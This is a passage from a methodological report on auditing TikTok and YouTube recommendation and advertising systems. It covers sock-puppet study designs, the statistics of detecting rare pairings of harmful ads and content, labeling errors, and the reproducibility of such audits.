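*Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok* (Pecher, Tuna and colleagues, 2026) tracked how the feeds of 68 accounts changed over time. The most informative group had 32 accounts, each trained on 25 videos that took one side on flat-earth theory, vaccines, climate change or US politics. In September 2025, these accounts used TikTok's website for about an hour a day for 15 days. GPT-4.1 classified each recommended video from its description and soundtrack. Each account watched, liked and bookmarked the videos that matched its topic and opinion. It did the same with every video about cooking, the neutral topic, and skipped everything else.

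| Topic | Videos on the topic | Popularity of its leading hashtags (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| US politics | 5,117 | 31.1 |
| Flat earth | 735 | 0.6 |
| Vaccines | 126 | 22.3 |
| Climate change | 6 | 1.2 |

The paper's appendix gives lower counts (3,010, 472, 121 and 3), but in the same order. Popularity alone does not explain the differences. The vaccine hashtags were about 70 percent as popular as the political ones, but TikTok recommended roughly 40 times as many political videos. Flat-earth hashtags were half as popular as those on climate change, but the accounts received over 100 times as many flat-earth videos.

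For every topic except politics, cooking videos eventually dominated the feed. Pecher and colleagues interpret this as a neutralizing effect and see signs that TikTok suppresses topics associated with misinformation. They may be right, but the accounts' own rules could also explain the result. The accounts liked and bookmarked every cooking video they received, and an account that rarely received a vaccine video had almost nothing else to like. TikTok may have been responding to those likes and bookmarks. To separate the two explanations, the researchers would need matched accounts that skipped cooking videos.

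In January 2026, four more accounts watched videos from both sides of US politics equally. The researchers scored the balance of political videos from +1 (all supporting Trump or the right) to −1 (all anti-Trump or left-leaning). The score moved from about −0.7 to −0.8. If the scale is linear, the anti-Trump or left-leaning share rose from about 85 to 90 percent. Pecher and colleagues acknowledge that news events at the time might explain this. Without an earlier or later run to compare, the researchers can't tell whether TikTok's algorithm favored these videos or people posted and watched more videos critical of Trump that month.

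### Tracking from other websites

Even an account with a controlled history on one platform may have a history elsewhere. Google collects data from other websites that use its services, such as Google Analytics, and its privacy policy allows it to use this data for recommendations. Chouaki, Nazir and Siby (2026), in *Auditing the Impact of Cross-Site Web Tracking on YouTube*, cite research that found Google trackers on 72 percent of websites.

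One audit used 100 automated browsers that were not logged in to Google. Each browser first watched one sports video on YouTube, because the homepage recommended nothing until the browser had watched something. Most of the browsers then visited news articles on other sites, including articles that fact-checkers had rated false, and returned to YouTube. Some used Chrome with its default settings, which allow tracking, and others used Brave, which blocks it.

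In the preliminary results, YouTube's recommendations became slightly more similar in wording and meaning to known false claims in Chrome, by 0.0134 on a scale from −1 to 1, but not in Brave. This suggests that reading news elsewhere can affect YouTube's recommendations, but the measure is crude, since a video that debunks a false claim also resembles it. YouTube might also be responding to differences between Chrome and Brave other than tracking.

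Auditors can prevent most accidental tracking by giving each account a new browser profile and never using it for anything else. On phones, they can reset the advertising identifier, as Kaplan and colleagues did before creating their accounts. But this also removes the browsing history that real users have. A man in debt has probably compared loans on other websites, and an advertising system may infer more about his money trouble from those visits than from the videos he watches. An auditor could include browsing history as a second trait by creating four groups of accounts that only watch debt advice, only visit loan websites, do both, or do neither.

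## How to find and measure rare pairings of ads and content

Betting ads are common enough that an auditor can find a difference between matched accounts by recording a few hundred ad slots from each, but a betting ad directly beside a debt video may appear only once in thousands of slots. To measure that pairing, the auditor has to decide what counts as "beside", how many slots to record, and how far to trust the software that labels them.

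### What to record

An auditor who wants to measure pairings has to treat each advertisement and its neighbors as one observation. For every advertising slot, harmful or not, the log should contain:

- the account, the session and the position in the feed
- the items immediately before and after the advertisement, in order
- the times at which each item appeared on the screen and left it
- any label that the platform or the creator attached, such as "Sponsored" or "Paid partnership"
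- a screenshot or recording of the advertisement and its neighbors

Collecting this data can itself change the feed. *From Scroll to Sale* (Sabri, Mai and colleagues, 2026) ran 56 automated TikTok accounts in March and April 2026 and recorded 80,169 videos, including 24,255 advertisements. TikTok's app reveals a video's ID only through the share function. The researchers were testing whether sharing changes the advertisements an account receives, so they took a screenshot of each video just before scrolling on. However, a screenshot shows only a single moment, and without the ID it is hard to check later whether TikTok removed the video.

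### How near is near enough

The advertising industry has a written answer, from the same alliance that defined the "brand safety floor". GARM's *Adjacency Standards Framework* sets a minimum distance for each format:

| Format | Content that counts as adjacent |
|---|---|
| Feed | One item on either side of the advertisement |
| Stories | One item on either side |
| Recorded video | The video that carries the advertisement |
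| Recorded audio | A stretch before and after, each as long as the advertisement |

GARM meant these distances for sensitive but acceptable content, and concluded from a review of consumer research that advertisements should be farther from harmful content. The World Federation of Advertisers announced the standards in *GARM announces guidelines on misinformation, standards on ad placements* (2022). It discontinued GARM in August 2024, but platforms still use the one-item rule. X's *Sensitivity Settings* applies to one slot above an advertisement and one below, though X warns that it "cannot guarantee 100% effectiveness". Meta's filters also cover the content above or below an advertisement, according to AdExchanger's *Meta's in-feed brand suitability tools are ready for prime time*.

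An auditor studying harm to users doesn't have to adopt these distances. A man might watch a debt video for three minutes, skip a recipe after one second and then see the bookmaker's offer. The offer is two positions after the debt video, which puts it outside the rule, but he has hardly had time to think about anything else. If the log includes times, the auditor can also count advertisements that appear within, say, 30 seconds of a debt video.

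The auditor should choose the distance before looking at the data because it has a large effect on the result. If harmful content fills 1 percent of positions at random, the share of advertisements with at least one harmful neighbor is

1 − 0.99ᵏ

where k is the number of neighboring positions that count. The share is 1 percent if only the item directly above counts, 2 percent with one item on either side, and 5.9 percent with three on either side.

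### How many slots it takes

Suppose the pairing occurs in 1 of every 10,000 advertising slots, and that slots are independent of one another. The chance of recording no pairing in n slots is

(1 − 0.0001)ⁿ

To have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one, the auditor needs this to fall to 0.05, so

n = ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.9999 ≈ 29,956

Sabri and colleagues' 24,255 advertisements would have given them a 91 percent chance. They would have needed about 330 million slots for a pairing as rare as the one X described in its lawsuit.

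By the same formula, an auditor who finds no pairings in n slots can rule out only rates above about 3 ÷ n, at the 95 percent confidence level. If 10,000 slots contain no pairing, the true rate could still be nearly 3 in 10,000, three times the 1 in 10,000 the auditor was looking for.

Finding one pairing isn't enough to estimate the rate usefully. If an auditor sees one pairing in 30,000 advertising slots, the true rate probably lies between 1 in 1.2 million and 1 in 5,400. To estimate the rate to within about 20 percent, the auditor would need to find roughly 100 pairings, which would take a million slots if pairings occur in 1 of every 10,000.

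### Why slots from one account count for less

These figures assume independent slots, which slots from the same account are not. The usual correction divides the number of slots by

1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of slots per account and ρ measures how alike they are. It is 0 if two slots from one account are no more alike than two from different accounts, and 1 if all the slots in an account have the same outcome.

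Sabri and colleagues ran two copies of every account, so their data give an idea of how large ρ can be. Of two accounts named "Jacob", both aged 26 and both only scrolling, one had advertisements in 26.0 percent of its 1,400 videos and the other in 20.2 percent of its 1,196. If slots were independent, a gap that wide would occur in about one of every 2,000 such pairs. Most pairs were closer. Across the 16 pairs in the first of the audit's two studies, the variance between the copies' advertising shares was about 3.8 times what independent slots would produce. With about 1,340 videos per account, that implies a ρ of roughly 0.002.

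Even a ρ as small as 0.002 affects what an auditor would need for a 95 percent chance of seeing a 1-in-10,000 pairing, as the table shows.

| Slots per account | Correction | Total slots needed | Accounts needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.2 | 35,900 | 359 |
| 1,000 | 3.0 | 89,800 | 90 |
| 5,000 | 11.0 | 329,500 | 66 |

Running each account for 5,000 slots instead of 1,000 saves only 24 accounts. In very short runs, however, the platform has gathered little information about the user, so Sabri and colleagues collected at least 1,000 videos per account. They also found that the share of ads rose as an account watched more, so an auditor who stopped after 100 videos would see disproportionately few ads.

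A value of ρ for advertising in general may not apply to a particular pairing. If every account has about the same small risk, ρ will be close to zero. If one account in 100 is shown the pairing in 1 percent of its slots and the others are never shown it, ρ is about 0.01, and an auditor recording 1,000 slots per account would need around 330 accounts. A simpler calculation gives a similar figure, since a 95 percent chance of including at least one affected account requires 299 accounts.

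### What chance alone would produce

Some pairings will occur even if the platform chooses advertisements and content with no regard to each other. If betting fills 2 percent of advertising slots and debt videos fill 1 percent of content positions, the expected share of advertising slots with a betting advertisement directly below a debt video is

0.02 × 0.01 = 0.0002, or 0.02 percent

An auditor who finds the pairing in 0.1 percent of slots has found it five times as often as chance predicts. In 10,000 independent slots, that would be 10 pairings instead of the expected 2, and 10 or more would occur by chance less than once in 20,000 audits. In 1,000 slots, it would be a single pairing, and at least one would occur by chance in about 18 percent of audits.

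The auditor has to calculate the rate expected by chance over the same distance used for the count. If the auditor counts pairings within three items on either side of the advertisement, the expected rate is about 0.12 percent, so an observed rate of 0.1 percent is slightly lower than expected.

Pooling accounts can also create an excess when the same people get both items, as in the earlier debt example. Suppose betting fills 10 percent of the advertising slots and debt videos fill 5 percent of the content in two of ten equally active accounts, and the other eight see neither. The averages across all ten are again 2 percent and 1 percent, but chance alone now produces the pairing in 0.1 percent of all slots, which is the same fivefold excess.

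The auditor should therefore calculate how many pairings to expect by chance separately for each account. One way is to leave the rest of the feed unchanged, shuffle the account's advertisements among its own advertising slots a few thousand times, and count the pairings after each shuffle. Shuffling only within short stretches of a session is safer, because betting advertisements and debt videos may both become more common as the account keeps watching, and they would then coincide more often than their averages suggest.

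If the actual count is well above the shuffled ones, something is bringing the advertisement and the subject together. An advertiser may have paid to appear beside that subject, or the platform may use the current video to choose the next advertisement. If the count matches chance, the man in debt is harmed no less, but the pairing happens because each system tailors its choices to him separately, as in the example of the football fan who watches debt advice.

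### Mistakes in labeling

Nobody can watch 100,000 slots, so auditors use software to label them, and rare events make small error rates very costly. Suppose the labeler detects 99 percent of harmful pairings and wrongly flags 1 percent of everything else. At a true rate of 1 in 10,000, the result for 100,000 slots is

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful pairings (10) | about 10 | about 0 |
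| Other slots (99,990) | about 1,000 | about 98,990 |

Only one flag in 100 is correct. An auditor who reported every flag as a finding would overestimate the rate by a factor of 100, at about 1 in 100.

Subtracting the expected false alarms works only if the auditor knows the labeler's error rate almost exactly. If the labeler wrongly flags 1.1 percent of slots and the auditor believes it is 1 percent, the corrected estimate will be 11 in 10,000 instead of the true 1. The auditor is unlikely to know the rate that well, since a labeler that makes no mistakes in 300 checks could still have an error rate of 1 percent.

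It is better for people to check every flag, which takes about 17 hours for 1,010 flags at a minute each. They should also check a random sample of the slots the software passed, although a sample of ordinary size will give little information about how many rare pairings the software missed.

Labeling the advertisement and the content separately also helps, because a mistake about one item then usually causes a false alarm only if the other item is also flagged. Suppose betting ads and debt videos appear at the earlier rates of 2 percent and 1 percent, and each has its own labeler with the same error rates as before. If the errors are independent, 100,000 slots will produce about 59 flagged pairs, of which about 20 are real. Having only one in three flags correct is still poor, but an auditor can check 59 pairs in an hour.

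Advertisements are easier to label than harmful content. Sabri and colleagues' software identified advertisements by looking for a red button that invites the viewer to act, and then for words such as "sponsored". It was right 99.6 percent of the time on a sample with equal numbers of advertisements and other videos, and made no errors on a random sample. Harmful content has no such markers. *Inconsistencies in Classification of Online News Articles* (2026) found that brand safety services, which classify content professionally, gave different ratings to the same articles on subjects such as violence and crime.

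An auditor who buys ratings from such a service should also check what it analyzed, because a text-based rating would be almost useless for a feed of short videos. The Media Rating Council, which accredits measurement services in the United States, distinguishes between tools that rate a website from its text and keywords and those that also analyze images, video and audio. Ivie, Torrieri and colleagues (2025) report in *Policy for Property-Level Ad Verification Representations* that vendors were marketing text-only tools as "brand safety" and that few had sought accreditation for tools that analyze more than text.

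### Where to look

An auditor with enough accounts and careful labels can measure one pairing for one persona, but covering every possible persona is harder. Ten yes-or-no traits combine into 1,024 personas. At 29,956 slots each, auditing them all would need almost 31 million slots, which would take about 150 years at the pace of Sabri and colleagues' audit.

Each added variable makes an audit larger, but an audit with few variables may miss the cases in which the system fails. Matias, Hounsel and Feamster (2021) call this problem "dimensional complexity" in *Software-Supported Audits of Decision-Making Systems*. They wrote software to generate test advertisements, and volunteers submitted 477 of them to Facebook and Google before the 2018 US elections to see whether the companies would mistake them for election advertising. Facebook wrongly prohibited 4.2 percent overall but 17.5 percent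 of those for government websites. An audit that left out government websites would have made Facebook's system look better.

With 50 categories of advertisement and 100 of content, there are 5,000 possible kinds of pairing to check. The auditor can count them all without recording extra slots, but testing each at the usual 5 percent level could make about 250 look unusual by chance. The auditor therefore needs to confirm any unusual pairing in new data.

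**Random search.** The auditor draws personas at random from a description of the real population, such as a survey, and records what each one is shown. Sekwenz, Gsenger and colleagues (2025) note in *Doing Audits Right?* that simple random sampling can be used to evaluate how prevalent illegal content is. But it is inefficient for rare harms. If 1 percent of users are in serious debt, about 99 of every 100 accounts will simulate people who are not.

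In a **risk-guided search**, the auditor starts where harm seems likely, as the Journal did with accounts that followed young gymnasts. *Before & After* (2024) describes how automated browsers with different personas crawled misinformation websites and found advertisements for 23 Fortune 500 companies. A single brand appeared on as many as 86 of the sites. Adalytics' *"AI" brand safety technology* similarly examined advertisements on web pages chosen because advertisers would probably object to them, including one titled "Decapitation". Both studies found many real cases, but they could not be used to estimate what share of a brand's advertising ended up in such places, because the researchers had not looked at the rest of it.

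In an **adaptive search**, the auditor uses early results to choose which personas to sample further. The pairing itself is too rare to guide this choice, so the auditor can start by measuring how often each half appears. If debt videos fill 10 percent of a persona's content and betting ads fill 10 percent of its advertising slots, 100 slots will almost certainly include at least one of each. An auditor with 30,000 slots could give 100 personas 100 slots each, then divide the remaining 20,000 among the ten personas with the most of both. If one of those ten meets the pairing in 1 percent of its slots, it would yield about 20 cases in the second round, compared with about three if the auditor had divided all 30,000 slots equally among the 100 personas.

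The auditor should not use the first round to estimate the rate. Suppose 100 personas all have a true rate of 1 in 1,000 and each gets 100 slots. About ten of them will record a pairing by chance. If the auditor keeps only those ten, their apparent rate is at least 1 in 100, which is ten times too high. The second round uses new slots, so it does not have this bias.

Even an accurate rate for the risky personas does not give the prevalence among all users. Suppose people in debt account for 1 percent of slots and see the pairing in 1 percent of those, which adds 1 in 10,000 to the overall prevalence. The auditor also records 3,000 slots for everyone else and finds no pairings. The rate for this group could still be as high as 1 in 1,000, and because the group accounts for 99 percent of slots, it could add almost 10 in 10,000. The overall prevalence could be anywhere from 1 to 11 in 10,000.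 Nearly all of that uncertainty comes from people who are not in debt, whom the auditor had the least reason to study.

Sekwenz and colleagues nevertheless recommend samples aimed at specific risks, combined with legal analysis of their content, for the yearly audits that the EU's Digital Services Act requires of large platforms. This makes sense if the purpose is to find out whether a safeguard fails. Auditors must justify their sample size and method, but practice varies widely. *Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis showing that some audit firms rely heavily on data the platforms report about themselves.

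### Advertising to minors on TikTok

The TikTok audit of teenage and young adult accounts shows that a small study can establish a lot when the effect is large. The Digital Services Act prohibits platforms from showing minors advertisements based on profiling, but it defines an advertisement as something the platform is paid to promote. Solarova and colleagues tested whether TikTok tailored these advertisements to minors, and whether it did the same with promotional posts outside the definition.

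The researchers created pairs of accounts with the same interest and gender, one registered as 16 or 17 and the other as 20 or 21. The age gap was small so that any difference would reflect legal status more than generational tastes. All the accounts used TikTok's website through German internet addresses. On the first day, each account searched for its interest and watched up to 25 relevant videos. It then spent an hour a day on TikTok for ten days, at the same time as its partner. It watched, liked and bookmarked every video related to its interest and skipped the rest.

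The researchers started with four pairs but dropped the one interested in politics because its feeds had filled with AI-generated satire and Pakistani politics, which were hard for both the software and the human reviewers to classify. The remaining three pairs received 7,095 videos, of which the software classified 1,346 as commercial: 543 formal advertisements, 52 promotional posts that their creators had labeled as such, and 751 without a label.

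The researchers measured tailoring as

profiling effect = share of the account's advertisements that match its interest − share on the same subject among the other accounts in its age group

For the 17-year-old interested in fitness, 40 of 45 promotional posts were about fitness (88.9 percent), compared with 10 of 192 for the other two minors (5.2 percent), a difference of 83.7 percentage points.

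| Account | Videos | Formal ads | Profiling in formal ads (points) | Promotional posts | Profiling in promotional posts (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beauty, 16 | 651 | 21 | −23.8 | 148 | +86.3 |
| Beauty, 21 | 1,088 | 6 | +16.4 | 240 | +60.5 |
| Fitness, 17 | 876 | 0 | no ads | 45 | +83.7 |
| Fitness, 20 | 2,341 | 301 | +10.4 | 233 | +67.2 |
| Gaming, 16 | 868 | 7 | +33.3 | 44 | +93.2 |
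| Gaming, 21 | 1,271 | 208 | +14.4 | 93 | +87.3 |

Solarova and colleagues found no consistent profiling of minors in TikTok's formal advertising and conclude that it complied with the ban. They report that profiling in the promotional posts shown to minors was 5 to 8 times as strong as in the formal advertisements shown to adults, which the law allows TikTok to tailor.

That ratio compares two kinds of advertising as well as two age groups. In promotional posts alone, the effect for minors was only 1.1 to 1.4 times that for adults with the same interest. TikTok's recommender apparently tailors these posts to everyone, including minors. This still supports the researchers' legal argument, but it is not evidence that TikTok singles out minors.

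The finding about formal advertisements is weaker than it appears because the three minors saw only 28 of them. The paper marks the gaming account's +33.3 points as statistically significant, but that figure comes from three matching advertisements out of seven. An exact test, which suits such small numbers better, gives a p-value of about 0.08. The audit does show that TikTok gave minors far fewer formal advertisements, in 1.2 percent of their videos compared with 11 percent for adults, but it is still uncertain whether TikTok tailored those few.

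The numbers are larger for promotional posts, but there was only one minor account for each interest and no twin accounts. The paper's significance tests treat every post as independent. A permutation test on the three minors could not give a p-value below 1/6, because there are six ways to assign three interests to three accounts. Including the adults lowers the limit to 1/36, or about 0.03. The size of the effect is more convincing than either p-value. About 90 percent of each minor's promotional posts matched its interest, compared with 0 to 6 percent of the other minors' posts.

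The accounts' behavior probably made the effect larger than it would be for real teenagers. The accounts liked everything on one subject, including the promotional posts, and skipped all other videos. The researchers acknowledge that adolescents usually have several interests and that new accounts may not show how TikTok treats older ones.

Labeling errors matter less here than they would for rare pairings. A small AI model classified each video from three frames, and two of the researchers checked 113 of its decisions by hand. One judged the type of advertising to be correct in 90.3 percent of cases, the other in 88.5 percent. Ordinary videos mistaken for promotion could make the profiling look stronger than it is, because such videos in a fitness fan's feed will usually be about fitness. But if a tenth of the minors' 237 promotional posts were mistakes of this kind, removing them would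 lower the overall share that matched the accounts' interests only from 91.6 to 90.6 percent.

The audit did not examine what appeared next to the advertisements, and it would have been too small to find a rare pairing reliably. If 1 commercial post in 10,000 appeared beside something harmful, recording 1,346 of them would give a 13 percent chance of finding at least one case.

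## Whether the findings can be reproduced

Solarova and colleagues collected their TikTok data over ten days, with one account for each combination of age and interest. Another team could check their findings in three ways:

- It could repeat the calculations on the original recordings. A different result would mean that someone had made a mistake or left something out.
- It could run the same kind of accounts again later, to see whether TikTok still behaves the same way.
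- It could use a different but equally reasonable method, such as another rule for deciding which videos count as promotional.

A finding can pass one of these checks and fail another. *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (Center for Open Science, 2026) describes similar checks by SCORE, a program of 865 researchers who tested claims from the social and behavioral sciences. About half of the claims came out exactly the same from the same data, and about half held up in new data. When other analysts chose their own methods for the same data, only about a third of their results were close to the original figure, although most supported the same conclusion. Success on one check was only modestly related to success on another. Audits are also hard to reproduce because a platform can change its software between two runs.

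### Repeating two audits of TikTok

In *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok*, Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues (2025) tried to repeat two studies of how TikTok responds to its users. One was *An Empirical Investigation of Personalization Factors on TikTok*, whose experiments were by then more than three and a half years old. The other was a 2024 study by Vombatkere and colleagues.

In January and February 2025, the researchers ran pairs of accounts on TikTok's website. One account in each pair did something extra, such as liking some videos or watching them for longer, while the other served as a control. Each account logged in four times, about a day apart, and scrolled through 250 videos per session.

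| Question | Earlier audits | 2025 repetition |
|---|---|---|
| Does location affect the feed? | Yes | Yes, strongly |
| How many videos match the account's interests? | 30 to 50 percent | About 36 percent |
| Which action has the most influence? | Following a creator | Watching for longer |
| Does watching more than 75 percent of a video matter? | Hardly | Yes, especially watching it four times |
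| How similar are the feeds of identical accounts? | 35 percent | 10 percent |

Only the first two of the five results held. When the researchers repeated some of their own experiments with new accounts soon afterward, they found no significant differences, so the method seems stable over short periods.

Some of the failures are less certain than they look. The researchers requested TikTok's records of their accounts under European data protection law. The records matched the accounts' viewing almost exactly, but for most accounts they did not include the likes and follows. Ordinary accounts that used only the website had the same gap, while actions taken in the phone app appeared normally. TikTok's recommender may therefore never have received the likes and follows, in which case the experiment could not show that they matter less than watching. (Solarova and colleagues' accounts also used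 the website. Unless TikTok had begun to register likes made there by December 2025, what the accounts watched may explain the profiling by itself.)

The ranking of actions also depends on the measure. Mosnar and colleagues ranked watching first because the hashtags in two accounts' feeds became less similar when one account watched some videos for longer, though only by 1 to 2 percent. They also measured popularity, since a feed that has adapted to someone's tastes should contain more obscure videos. By that measure, likes and follows had the larger effect. Average popularity fell by 67 percent for accounts that liked videos or followed creators at random, compared with 18 percent for their controls. It fell by only 2 percent for accounts that watched random videos for longer, compared with 38 percent for their controls.

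The drop in similarity from 35 to 10 percent is also doubtful. In the location experiment, control accounts that were all in the United States and behaved identically had feeds that were 25 to 38 percent similar. That would mean similarity has changed little since the earlier audit.

### Who was to blame

Mosnar and colleagues found faults in the original audits. The published code for the 2022 study was incomplete, and they had to work out the structure of its database from what remained. The link to the 2024 study's code did not work. The papers left out details such as how long an account should watch a video, and in places did not match their code. In some experiments, accounts watched a smaller share of the videos they were supposed to like than of other videos, which could have led TikTok to infer the wrong preference.

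TikTok had also changed since the earlier audits. About one video in four was now an advertisement and one in 20 a livestream, far more than before. TikTok changed the structure of its web pages several times during the work, and each change could break the researchers' software. It banned five of the roughly 40 accounts toward the end of the audit and 15 more afterward. In Italy it banned accounts so quickly that the researchers could not run the audit there. This may have been partly the researchers' fault, because some of the proxy servers meant to place accounts in particular countries were located elsewhere.

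The researchers think changes to the platform may be a greater obstacle than faults in the original studies, which auditors could easily avoid. But one of those faults also makes the platform's changes hard to identify. The earlier auditors did not release the videos their accounts received, so nobody can tell whether TikTok changed its algorithm or just had different videos to recommend.

Mosnar and colleagues also made their own changes, including new countries and interests for the accounts. *Reproducibility in Recommender Systems* (Said, 2026), a survey of the reproducibility papers at a leading conference on these systems, reports that such changes are common and that researchers often add models or measures instead of strictly repeating an experiment. The additions can be useful, but if the result differs, they may be the cause.

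### How auditors contradicted each other about YouTube

Different methods can produce different findings even if the platform stays the same. By 2024, some studies had found that YouTube steered viewers toward popular, mainstream videos, while others had found that it steered them toward niche and extreme ones. In *How Audit Methods Impact Our Understanding of YouTube's Recommendation Systems*, Chandio, Dar and Nithyanand (2024) tested whether the auditors' own choices could explain the disagreement.

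Each sock puppet watched 32 training videos, either mainstream or niche, then opened one starting video and followed recommendations for ten steps. The researchers ran different settings at the same time. They then subtracted the difference between identical runs from the difference between settings, as Hannák and colleagues did with twin accounts.

The table shows the effect on the average number of views (in millions) of the videos YouTube recommended. A negative figure means identical runs differed more than runs with different settings.

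| Choice | Effect | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Training videos, with a mainstream starting video | 0.84 | 0.34 to 1.33 |
| Training videos, with a niche starting video | 1.82 | 1.46 to 2.19 |
| Starting video, after mainstream training | 1.51 | 0.73 to 2.31 |
| Starting video, after niche training | 2.87 | 2.68 to 3.05 |
| Clearing the account's history or keeping it | 2.65 | 1.82 to 3.46 |
| Recording the first step or the tenth | 5.86 | 5.04 to 6.67 |
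| Logging in or only keeping cookies | 0.05 | −0.90 to 0.99 |
| Watching 50 or 25 percent of each video | −1.03 | −3.52 to 1.53 |
| Clicking a link or loading its address | 0.02 | −0.59 to 0.64 |

A single starting video tended to affect the recommendations more than the 32 videos before it, and the number of steps affected them most. Recommended videos averaged 13.7 million views at the first step and 6.0 million at the tenth. Two auditors could therefore record the recommendations correctly but report different findings. One who stopped after the first step could report that YouTube favors popular videos, while one who continued could report a drift toward less popular ones.

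Chandio and colleagues conclude that auditors can save money by watching only part of each video. However, the interval for watching 50 or 25 percent of a video is wide enough to include an effect as large as that of the starting video. The advice might also fail on other platforms, since Mosnar and colleagues found that longer viewing had a strong effect on TikTok. A tenth of a TikTok video may last only a second or two, while a tenth of a long YouTube video may be enough to count as a view.

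Chandio and colleagues compared the methods of two audits that found political leanings in opposite directions, an early version of Haroon and colleagues' audit and one by Ibrahim and colleagues. They did not rerun any of the audits that disagreed. The two audits differed in how they maintained accounts, how much of each video they watched and where they started. Chandio and colleagues suggest all three choices could have mattered, although their own tests found no significant effect of watch time.

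### Why combinations are harder to repeat

The TikTok and YouTube audits measured averages over hundreds of videos. A harmful combination is harder to reproduce because the same two items have to appear together again. If a post has an 80 percent chance of still being online a month later, and an advertising campaign has an independent 50 percent chance of still running, there is only a 40 percent chance that both are still available. The advertisement must then win the auction for the right slot, against bids and budgets that change by the minute. If a bookmaker has spent its daily budget by noon, its advertisement will not appear in an afternoon run.

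An auditor can avoid part of this problem by trying to reproduce a kind of pairing, such as any betting advertisement beside any debt video, rather than the same posts. Posts disappear, as Bekavac and Mayer found when they looked for recorded posts in research interfaces, but others on the same subject usually replace them. Dates still matter, because an audit during a football tournament will probably find more betting advertisements than one in a quiet week.

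Small counts make the comparison harder. Suppose one audit finds three harmful pairings and a second, with the same number of independent slots, finds none. If the rate has not changed, each of the three was equally likely to turn up in either audit, so the chance that all three would fall in the first is

(1/2)³ = 12.5 percent

Finding no harmful pairings in the second audit is weak evidence of improvement unless the first audit found at least five. With five, the probability of this result if nothing had changed is (1/2)⁵, or about 3 percent, which is below the usual 5 percent significance level.

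A company may also clean up the cases that outsiders look for. Reuters (2025) reported that Meta did this with its Ad Library, a public database of advertisements. Japanese regulators were searching the library for scams, so Meta's staff identified the most common search terms, ran the same searches repeatedly and deleted the fraudulent advertisements they found. After a few months they were finding fewer than 100 in a week, and none in its last four days. According to internal documents, the aim was to make the scams "not findable" for "regulators, investigators, and journalists". Meta later built lists of likely search terms for other countries.

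Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, replied that the company had also removed those advertisements from its platforms, so fewer scams were running. He may be right, but a regulator who repeated the same searches would have overestimated the improvement. A company that knew an auditor's personas could treat them in much the same way, although the Ad Library is not a personalized feed.

### What a failed repetition means

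If a later audit fails to find a harm, the platform may have fixed the whole problem or only the reported case. The advertisements or posts may have changed, or the new accounts may not be working properly. None of these would refute the original finding. For example, even perfect safeguards on X today would not change whether it placed IBM's advertisement beside a pro-Nazi post in November 2023.

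Results can also differ by chance. Kaplan and colleagues ran each of their TikTok experiments five times with new accounts. In three of the five runs, the "Not Interested" button reduced cooking videos significantly more than skipping did. If the true rate of significant results is 60 percent, two teams that each ran the experiment once would reach different conclusions 48 percent of the time (2 × 0.6 × 0.4), even if TikTok had not changed.

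If a harmful combination no longer appears, auditors can use extra accounts to narrow down the cause. One group should follow the original persona exactly, and another should differ in ways that should not matter, such as being 34 instead of 35 or watching different videos about debt. If the harm has disappeared only for the original persona, the company has probably patched just the reported case. Auditors should also track a harmless pairing that the platform ought to produce, such as cookware advertisements beside recipes. If that disappears too, the accounts may have stopped working or the platform may have changed its advertising generally.

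A repeat test that finds the same harm is easier to interpret. Global Witness, a campaign group, told TikTok in April 2025 that the app was directing children to pornography, and TikTok said it had fixed the problem. The group tested again in late July and got the same results, according to Vice's *Is the TikTok Algorithm Pushing Porn to Kids*. The investigation used seven new accounts posing as 13-year-olds on factory-reset phones, according to Nicolaci da Costa's *TikTok searches pushed 13-year-olds toward pornographic content, report says*. Seven accounts are too few to measure whether the problem had become rarer, but enough to show that the fix was incomplete.

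### What a repeatable audit would publish

Most papers in the social and behavioral sciences still do not share their data and code, according to WesternU's *Can Published Findings Be Reproduced*. The disclosures that would have answered X's complaint about Media Matters let readers judge an audit, but a team that wants to repeat one needs more:

| Material | What another team can do with it |
|---|---|
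| Persona files with every setting, and the starting videos | Create the same accounts without guessing |
| Complete code and random seeds | Make the accounts follow the same rules and repeat the same random choices |
| Log of every action, with times | Check whether the accounts did what the paper describes |
| Raw captures of everything the platform sent | Recalculate the results and try other measures |
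| Failed runs, including bans and rejected accounts | See whether the missing accounts could have changed the result |
| Labeling rules, and a sample labeled by people | Apply the same definitions of harm and check new software against them |

A random seed is a number that makes software repeat the same sequence of random choices. It can reproduce which videos an account liked, but it doesn't affect the platform's own randomness.

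Raw captures are probably the most valuable item, because nobody can collect them again. Bekavac and Mayer used an open-source tool that saves the full response a platform sends to the browser. With such files, another team could measure similarity by hashtag or by subject and see whether the conclusion changes. A labeled collection also remains useful for years. *Does YouTube fight misinformation videos* describes how KInIT, a Slovak research institute, returned three years later to the videos from its 2021 audit to see which ones YouTube had removed.

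Failed runs matter because platforms ban some kinds of accounts more than others. Most of the accounts that TikTok banned after Mosnar and colleagues' audit had only watched videos, without liking or following anything. If bans during an audit follow the same pattern, accounts that like and follow will be overrepresented among those that remain.

Labeling with a language model is a newer obstacle to reproducing an audit, separate from the errors that any software makes. Kaplan and colleagues classified videos with a version of ChatGPT, and no one will be able to repeat that step once OpenAI withdraws the model. A sample labeled by people lets a later team measure how its own model differs.

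Some conferences already ask about such materials. Li, Chhabra and Wojcieszak published a checklist with *User-Side Interventions Reduce Harmful Content Exposure in Algorithmic Feeds*, their 2026 study of simulated YouTube users. They answered "partial" when asked whether they would release all their code and whether they had described their random seeds well enough for others to replicate the results. They also acknowledged that YouTube's changing algorithm and content limit reproducibility, a problem that even complete files would not solve.

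### Continuous audits

Auditors could see such changes as they happen by measuring repeatedly, but one-off evaluations are still the most common, according to *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025). That project repeatedly tests how models from OpenAI and DeepSeek moderate discussion of social issues. A personalized feed is harder to monitor because each account builds up a history that affects the next result.

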